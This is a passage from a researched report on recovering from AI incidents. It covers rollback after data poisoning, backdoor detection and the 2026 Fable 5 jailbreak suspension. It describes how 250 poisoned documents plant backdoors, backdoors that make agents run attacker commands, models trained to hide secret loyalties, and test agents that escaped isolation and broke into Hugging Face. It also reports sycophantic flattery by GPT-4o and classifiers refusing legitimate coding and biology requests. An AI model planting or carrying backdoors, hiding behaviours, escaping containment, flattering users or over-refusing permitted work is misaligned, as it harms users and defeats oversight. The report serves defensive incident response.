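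The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly and that a stopped model can restart at once. If a restart takes two hours, even a five-minute false alarm interrupts service for two hours, so the team needs stronger evidence before a full shutdown. The harm from copying weights doesn't build up evenly. Most of it comes when the copy is complete, so an hour's delay in responding may add almost no harm or allow nearly all of it. That is another reason to block bulk transfers automatically.

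### When containment spreads the damage

On 19 June 1944 the American submarine Albacore hit the Japanese aircraft carrier Taihō with a single torpedo. Fuel collected in the pit of the ship's jammed forward lift, according to the naval history site WW2DB, but the flight deck was undamaged and the carrier kept launching aircraft. The crew tried to clear the fumes, and the chief damage control officer eventually ordered the ventilation to full power and had doors and hatches opened wherever possible, according to Weapons and Warfare, another history site. This spread the vapour to parts of the ship it hadn't reached. Hours after the torpedo hit, the vapour exploded, and Taihō sank.

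Both accounts are popular histories rather than inquiry reports, and they give different times for the explosion, 13:30 and 14:30. WW2DB's description of the officer as a novice also deserves some caution. But both describe the same mistake of opening up the ship to clear the danger from one part of it.

Responders to an AI incident could do something similar by moving work off a suspect group of servers. But if an agent's files contain planted instructions, moving the agent to clean servers moves the instructions too. It is safer to pause the agent where it is, check its files, and start a fresh agent elsewhere with only the files that pass.

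A wrong diagnosis can also make a standard remedy dangerous. When a ship leans because water has collected on one side, the crew can balance it by letting water into the other side. According to the Navy lesson, they should correct half the lean, see what happens and then continue. But a ship may also lean because its centre of gravity is too high for it to stay upright. In that case, the crew must not add weight to the high side, because this could throw the ship over the other way. They have to get weight lower in the ship instead. One sign that the centre of gravity is too high is a slow, irregular roll in which the ship hangs at the end of each swing.

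Responders face a similar choice when an AI service slows down. If the cause is a rush of customers, adding servers will help. If an intruder has tampered with the software that new servers install, each added server gives the intruder another machine. Responders could do little harm and still find out which problem they have by adding one server and inspecting it before adding the rest.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

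The developer should first warn customers who could be hurt by the outage. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a list sorted by how much each customer depends on the model, so that a hospital gets a phone call while an individual subscriber gets an email. Other developers may also need a warning if their models could have the same weakness.

Legal deadlines often begin while responders are still containing the incident. The main ones for a developer of the most capable models are:

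| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |
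| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Breaches of personal data, to the national regulator | 72 hours where feasible |

A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay", as the AI Act requires. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the copying of weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

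Whether a company must report an incident also depends on how the rules define one. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has hurt nobody yet might therefore need no report to California under that heading, while a company that had signed the European code would have five days to report it. CoSAI adds that all 50 US states have their own data breach laws, that banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure face further rules, and that a company needs lawyers to work out which apply.

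The shortest of these deadlines leave no time for a full investigation. A first report can be brief, as long as it separates what the responders have observed from what they suspect and gives a time for the next one.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first open a formal dialogue with the provider, so this power is more useful against a developer that leaves a dangerous model running for weeks than on the first night of a break-in.

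## Finding a model version that can be trusted

Containment stops the harm but leaves customers with a restricted model or none at all. To restore full service, the developer needs a version of the model it can trust, and usually looks for one among its earlier versions. A rollback works well when the developer knows which change caused the fault, but it is much harder when the fault may be older than the last saved version.

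### What a rollback restores

A developer can roll back at least four parts of a deployment separately:

| Part | What it does | Risk in going back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's abilities and habits | The model loses its later safety training |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before every conversation | Old instructions may not suit the current tools |
| Classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | Jailbreaks discovered since then work again |
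| Serving code | Runs the model and connects it to its tools | Old security holes reopen |

The parts of a restored model must be compatible with each other. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of the tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbered pieces (tokens) a model works with. If old weights run with a newer tokenizer, the same number may stand for a different piece of text, and the answers will make no sense. Developers should therefore save the parts of each release together but be able to restore them one at a time. After a fault in the weights, for example, a developer would normally want to restore old weights but keep the newest classifiers.

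A rollback changes only what the model does next. If an agent has sent emails, changed files or leaked data, restoring the weights doesn't undo any of that. Responders can email corrections and recover the files if there is a backup, but they can't make leaked data secret again. They also need to check any notes the faulty agent left before its replacement reads them.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

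OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fairly simple rollback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

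The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users liked the answers. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

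This recovery was easy because the fault was visible within days, it began with a known update, and no intruder had touched the older version. Even so, users had the faulty model for several days, and the rollback couldn't reverse any decisions they had made on its advice.

### Faults planted in the training data

It is harder to tell when a hidden fault entered the model. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the training data to give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Much of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

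Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document paired a trigger with gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

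A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to compromise the models, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The study has important limits. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a serious danger, and the models were small by current standards. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

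Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger was present. The largest model did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts with one trigger and 10.5 per cent with another. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

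Those results came from about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though the attack still worked some of the time with an amount close to theirs. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor planted in the stage just before it. Later training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether it has.

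Poisoned pretraining data make rollback much less useful. Suppose an attacker has spread 500 poisoned documents evenly through the data. A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining was trained on about 250 of them, which may be enough to create a backdoor. A checkpoint from a fifth of the way through was trained on only about 100 and may not have the backdoor, but the developer would have to repeat most of the training. Unless the developer first found and removed the poisoned documents, retraining would also restore the backdoor.

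### Traits passed on through a model's outputs

A fault can also spread to models whose training data look harmless. Developers often make smaller or cheaper models by distillation, which trains a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one, the teacher. Outsiders can also use distillation to copy a model. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student could take on its teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them, which they called "subliminal learning".

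In one version of their experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They keep only the correctly formatted numbers and train a student model on them. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher. They also train a control student on numbers from a teacher that wasn't given the instruction. When the researchers ask both students for their favourite animal, the first often names the teacher's.

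van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with 10,000 number sequences for each trait. They confirmed the effect, but it was uneven. The model Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the matching numbers. When they used politicians instead of animals, one Qwen student named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

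Inspecting the data didn't help much. A simple program trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control teacher's did barely better than guessing.

A liking for pandas is harmless, but König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that a loss of safety can pass to a student too. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. They measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with, and calculated how much of the damage the student had taken on:

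**share passed on = (student − control student) ÷ (weakened teacher − normal teacher)**

At the strongest setting, the weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92 requests and its student with 60. The normal teacher complied with 4 and the control student with 6. The share passed on was (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 61 per cent. For Llama 2, the share was 32 per cent at the strongest setting. But at a milder setting, where the Llama teacher complied with 45 requests, its student complied with only 5. The experiments used small models of the same family and only one round of distillation.

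Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. Both of the other 2026 studies trained their students with LoRA or a variant of it, so they don't refute the finding about LoRA.

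Subliminal learning might also extend beyond distillation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent between models with the same origin, but cites recent work in which it occurred between models with different origins. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through the scores a judge model gives, even though the student never reads the judge's writing.

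Because the evidence is mixed, a developer should probably suspect every model that learned from a suspect model's answers or scores, and test it for the fault rather than assume the fault is there.

### Keeping a record of descent

To find all these models, the developer needs a family tree. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording each released checkpoint's data sources, filtering methods, dataset versions, training settings and test results. The record should also name the checkpoint's parent and any models that wrote or graded its training data.

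The developer has to record this at the time. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that engineers can often recreate the records of ordinary software by rebuilding it, but they can't do this for a model because training varies randomly.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a working system that writes a record at each of five stages, from training to evaluation. It stores one copy beside the output and another in a central registry, so anyone who has the weights can trace their origin even if the registry is down. Because an intruder might edit both copies, it would be sensible to keep a third that nobody can alter.

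If records are missing, engineers can compare the models' weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a screening method that found about 91 per cent of 160 related pairs, missing 14, and 99 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that recognises a model's descendants after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or compression. The test doesn't count a distilled student as a relative, because the student didn't inherit its weights from the teacher, so good records matter most for distilled models.

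Models related to a compromised one are easy to miss. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped models derived from the one in its July 2026 incident, but four days later it had to shut down another checkpoint from the same family.

Developers should also keep a suspect model's parent, even if they never intend to use it again. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that one method of detecting backdoors compares a model with the one it came from, and works less well when that earlier model is unavailable.

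### Choosing a version

CoSAI advises developers to keep inventories of their models, datasets and prompts, switch to a safe saved version during an incident, and later rebuild from a trusted one. The choice of that version could go in five steps:

1. **Date the fault.** The first sign gives only the latest date on which the fault could have begun. Responders also need the earliest, such as the day the intruder first had access to the training data. If they know what sets off the fault, they can try it on older versions, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Six tries are enough to search 64 versions, provided that the fault never faded after it appeared.
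2. **List the descendants.** These include every model that started from the suspect's weights or learned from its answers or scores. Nobody should release any of them until someone has checked it.
3. **Choose a candidate.** It should come from before the earliest plausible date, and its training data shouldn't include any suspect documents.
4. **Test the candidate.** Testers should look for the known fault and for others, using the deployment's own system prompt as well as different ones, because a trait may appear under only some prompts.
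5. **Rebuild everything around it.** Engineers should set up new servers, install code from a copy the intruder couldn't reach, and issue new credentials.

Responders also need to check that nobody has altered the weights file since the developer saved it. They can compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and compare it with one the developer stored out of the intruder's reach. If the two match, the file is the original, but a match doesn't show that the original training was clean. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that an attacker can hide in a model file ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for such code.

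### Five checkpoints and an uncertain date

Suppose a company has saved a new version of its model on the first of each month, from A in March to E in July. Each version was trained from the previous one. On 8 July a customer reports that an agent running E copied a private file to an outside server. The responders find tampered examples in June's training data, but they can't make E repeat the behaviour, so they can't test the older versions for it. The data store's logs have gaps, so they also can't rule out earlier tampering.

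They estimate a 40 per cent chance that the tampering first affected training in June, 35 per cent for May, 15 per cent for April, 8 per cent for March and 2 per cent for earlier. A version is clean only if the tampering began after the company saved it. Version D, for instance, is clean only if the tampering began in June.

Going back further is safer, but the company loses more. Suppose that restoring a faulty version would cost it 200 units, in customers' losses and a second recovery. The expected cost of each choice is then:

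**expected cost = cost of going back + chance of a fault × 200**

| Version | Chance it is clean | What the company loses, in addition to the losses above | Cost of going back | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (July) | 0% | Nothing | 0 | 200 |
| D (June) | 40% | A month's minor improvements | 5 | 125 |
| C (May) | 75% | Training against a recent jailbreak | 15 | 65 |
| B (April) | 90% | Skill with tools that many customers' agents use | 40 | 60 |
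| A (March) | 98% | Much of the model's coding ability | 100 | 104 |

B is narrowly the best choice. If restoring a faulty version cost 100 units, C would be better, at 40 units to B's 50. If it cost 1,000, the company should go back to A. A company whose model only recommends films could therefore accept a more recent version than one whose agents handle bank transfers.

A test can also change the choice. Suppose C passes a test that catches half of all faulty versions and never raises a false alarm. If the company ran the test in 200 such cases, C would be faulty in 50, and the test would catch 25. C would pass in the other 175 and be faulty in 25 of them, or 14 per cent. Its expected cost therefore falls to about 44. B is also less likely to be faulty, because C would have inherited any fault in B, but B's expected cost falls only to about 51, so the company should now restore C.

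If it does, it can keep its newest classifiers to make up for some of the lost training against jailbreaks. It also has to check models other than the five versions. If it used D's answers in June to train a small customer-support model, that model may be compromised too.

### Inspecting a bulkhead and inspecting a model

The naval comparison fails for checking repairs. After welders mend a bulkhead, inspectors can look at the weld and test the bulkhead with water pressure. The water pushes on every part of it at once, so a single test can find a leak that nobody suspected. A prompt, by contrast, tests only the model's response to that prompt. If a trigger consists of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers. At a million tries a second, testing them all would take roughly ten billion years.

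IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, studied hidden behaviours in models for several years in a programme called TrojAI. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that removing a hidden behaviour without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data. So even a version from before the break-in may have a hidden fault.

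Testers can do much better than guessing triggers at random. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to output parts of their poisoned training data when given certain prompts, and that an approximate trigger often works as well as the exact one. Its scanner uses both findings to narrow the search. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. However, the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well on backdoors with variable outputs, such as different kinds of insecure code.

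Searching for an unknown behaviour is harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model at length and then make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. Today's stronger models might do better, but the investigator had the advantage of knowing that every model had a hidden behaviour, which real responders would not know.

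A developer can use the same approach to measure how well its own testers detect hidden behaviours. It could plant harmless ones in some copies of its model, mix these with untouched copies, and count how many the testers find. If they found only half, a pass would be weak evidence that a model had no hidden behaviours of that kind.

Developers may also be able to catch a backdoor as it activates, even if nobody has found the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to predict with high accuracy when it was about to misbehave. The experimenters planted those backdoors themselves, so the detectors may be less accurate on a real attacker's backdoors. Still, a developer could run such a detector alongside the restored model to watch for triggers that testers never tried.

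## Bringing service back in stages

After a developer chooses which version of its model to restore, it still has to decide who gets access first and when to let in everyone else. Anthropic and the US government faced those decisions after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Nobody had broken in, so Anthropic had no reason to distrust its servers or weights. The case therefore tests only the last part of a recovery, restoring access.

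| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | A US export-control order arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The US Commerce Department allows Mythos 5 back for a list of US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
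| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The list of 26 June covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 came back first on Anthropic's own services. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

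### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut everyone out

Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to a controlled item counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both parties are in the United States. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that nationality drove the shutdown because of this "deemed export" rule. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no nationality checks in place. Amazon's cloud business withdrew both models in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

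Checking each account holder's nationality would have been of limited help, because many customers are companies whose software sends requests on behalf of their staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that this indirect use could also count as a deemed export. If 5 per cent of users at American companies were foreign nationals, spread at random, a company with 20 users would have a 36 per cent chance of having none, and a company with 100 users would have less than a 1 per cent chance. Most sizeable customers would therefore have had to separate their users' requests by nationality before Anthropic could legally serve any of those users.

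The second letter, on 26 June, made this unnecessary by listing organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The first order had barred those employees from the model, which could have kept some engineers away from the system they needed to repair.

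If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had agreed on such a list beforehand, those organisations might have kept access to Mythos 5 during the two weeks they lost it. Better software alone wouldn't have preserved their access, because the first order contained no exemption for them. For Fable 5, finer controls could have preserved access for Americans who had already proved their nationality and for companies able to filter their users. But collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people is a lot to demand just to avoid a rare kind of outage. It seems more sensible to verify organisations, and perhaps individuals who volunteer, and to test a switch that admits only them. Such checks would also be useful because Anthropic blocks some legitimate security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to trustworthy users.

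Anthropic could hardly have planned for this exact order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel because the department had previously advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Still, a developer can rehearse carrying out an instruction to stop serving one group of users without knowing who will give it or why.

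### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company hadn't taken the request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

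Anthropic judged the finding minor based on tests in which it gave other models the tasks in the Amazon report. Models including its own Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could produce the report's only exploit demonstration. But Fox Business reported that the workaround had unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific, and the officials quoted by Fox Business offered no test results against it. But the company had a strong commercial interest in the answer. Its comparison also covered only the tasks in the report, and a method demonstrated on easy flaws may work on harder ones. Anthropic says this method did not expose any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

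### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed scale for measuring a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The draft uses four scores:

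| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't offer | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
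| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, if it is worse when combined with another, or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

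Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, since presumably no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Fable 5 bypass would probably also be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, but it would score high for capability gain by the account in Fox Business. The scale therefore reduces much of the dispute to whether other available models can do the same things, which both sides could test. They could still disagree about which tasks and models to use, and a developer that scores its own jailbreaks has a reason to choose easy tasks. Another drawback is that the baseline moves, so a dangerous ability's score may fall to zero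 simply because a careless competitor has released a model that has it.

The level is supposed to determine how fast the developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It gives no response times for the lower levels.

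The rule for weighing false alarms, p > c ÷ (c + h), suggests how the response could vary if c is the hourly cost of restricting the model. Suppose that each level does four times as much harm as the last:

| Level | Hourly harm compared with the cost of restriction | Restrict before investigating if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | A quarter | 80% |
| CJS-2 | Equal | 50% |
| CJS-3 | 4 times | 20% |
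| CJS-4 | 16 times | 6% |

With these numbers, a developer should restrict the model on quite weak evidence of a critical jailbreak. Waiting to confirm the severity, as Anthropic proposes, could then be too slow. The restriction needn't be a full shutdown if blocking one capability or group of users would be enough.

### The repair and its side effects

When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong.

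A patient attacker may still get past the classifier, even though it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts should be easier to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

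The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones would get through. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained about refusals of basic biology questions after the model returned. Mistaken refusals are more disruptive for an agent halfway through a long job than in a chat. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Ordinary customers may see a very different rate, since the test doesn't represent typical work.

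A recovery target should therefore include a limit on false refusals. Otherwise a developer could meet its deadline with a model that prevents the fault by refusing many legitimate requests as well.

### A test for each widening

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. That order makes sense because the government could vet Mythos 5's users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Some Mythos 5 users also needed it urgently because they run or defend critical infrastructure.

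This staged return was flawed because outsiders couldn't tell what the next stage required. Lutnick wrote in his letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. A hospital or bank waiting for Fable 5 had no basis for estimating a return date.

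Naval crews have much clearer conditions for returning to a burned compartment. *Desmoking and Atmospheric Testing*, from the US Navy manual Damage Controlman, gives those for a fuel fire. Before crews use the installed fans to clear the smoke, they must put out the fire, search for hidden remnants, shut off the fuel and let the space cool. The electrical system must also be undamaged, since a spark could ignite leftover gas. They then test the air at the centre and all four corners of every level, where oxygen must be between 19.5 and 22 per cent. Even then, they return equipment to service only after checking that it works safely.

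An AI developer could write similar conditions before an incident. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Who has access | What must happen before the next group gets it |
|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | 300 varied attempts at the reported bypass all fail |
| Vetted organisations that most need the model | False refusals stay below an agreed limit for three days |
| A tenth of other users | Outside testers spend a week trying to reopen the fault and fail |
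| Everyone | The watch for recurrence continues until the incident closes |

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Someone outside the team that built the repair should judge the results, because that team will be under pressure to finish. The developer also has to be able to return to the previous stage quickly if a test fails.

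### Watching for a second fire

Firefighters on USS Bonhomme Richard seemed to have put out the last of the flames overnight, but they reignited, Martinez and Seyler reported in *Work continues to contain fire on Navy ship thought extinguished overnight* (2020). Navy crews guard against this by setting a reflash watch. According to *Locating the Seat of a Fire*, from Damage Controlman, one person stays near the source of the fire with a hose full of water under pressure, normally with at least one other person to help. Meanwhile, the team leader and a second hose team search the compartment for hidden fires, including along cables, under the deck plates and overhead.

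The AI equivalent of the watch is to keep trying the reported bypass and variations of it on the restored model. Whoever does this needs the authority to restrict the model immediately and a tested command for doing so. The equivalent of the search is to look for earlier uses of the bypass in the logs and to test other models for the same weakness. With 30-day log retention, the oldest records disappear every day, so the search has to start quickly.

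The watch should last longer for rarer faults. If an unrepaired fault would recur every two days on average when everyone has access, there is only about a 5 per cent chance of six quiet days in a row, so six quiet days are fairly good evidence that the repair worked. If only a tenth of users have access and recurrences fall in proportion, the developer would need 60 quiet days for the same confidence. Vetted users provide even less evidence about jailbreaks because few of them will attempt one. Testers can check the repair much faster by deliberately attacking the model, and Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5.

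The developer also needs a rule for closing the incident. One named person could close it when the watch has ended without further trouble and the search is complete. By then, the developer should have either removed each temporary restriction or made it permanent and assigned someone to be responsible for it. By that standard, Anthropic's incident was still open on 1 July, since the company was still trying to reduce false refusals. If the fault returns within, say, 30 days of closure, the developer should count it as the same incident. Otherwise, it could improve its reported restoration times by closing incidents too early.

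### How customers coped

Evidence of how customers coped is limited, and most of it comes from companies that resell access to models. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* attributes the small immediate damage to Fable 5 having been available for just three days. Suspending a model that businesses had relied on for a year would have been a harder test.

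Two software companies show the difference an automatic substitute makes. At GitLab, which hosts software projects, everyone who selected Fable 5 in the company's chat tool got an error. *Duo* (2026), GitLab's incident record, describes a sustained rise in errors until engineers removed the model, and users had to choose another by hand. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. This is Cosmic's own account, and it doesn't show whether the agents worked as well on the weaker model.

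Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute, but it wasn't entirely reliable. *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (Anthropic, 2026) records 42 minutes of errors on 17 June, and Anthropic logged two more Opus 4.8 incidents later that day. A log from IsDown (2026) lists six incidents naming Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before the suspension and five in the suspension's first five days. The extra customers may have contributed to the higher rate, but the numbers are small and the log doesn't list causes. *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that errors affected several Claude models at once on 23 June. A substitute from the same company can fail at the same time as the original, so customers with critical work should also have one from another provider.

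Customers first need to know where they use a model. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends listing every workflow that names one specific model and testing each substitute before it is needed. Gartner advises customers to decide which work may switch automatically instead of relying on the provider's default. An agent that drafts replies for a person to check could probably switch at once, while one that changes bank records should pause until someone has tested it on the new model. Some work may have to go back to people, who need to remember how to do it. Customers should also check that their contracts and privacy rules allow the substitute to handle the same data, and keep a record of when they switched.

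They also need a plan for switching back. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned, unless the customer changed the setting. This was cautious because the returning model had a new classifier and might refuse requests it had accepted in June. A customer could first try the restored model on a few old jobs, compare the results with the substitute's, and move the rest only if the results are good enough.

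## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Unlike the suspension of Fable 5, this incident required both companies to detect an intruder, stop it and rebuild what it had altered. OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute for much of the company's own response.

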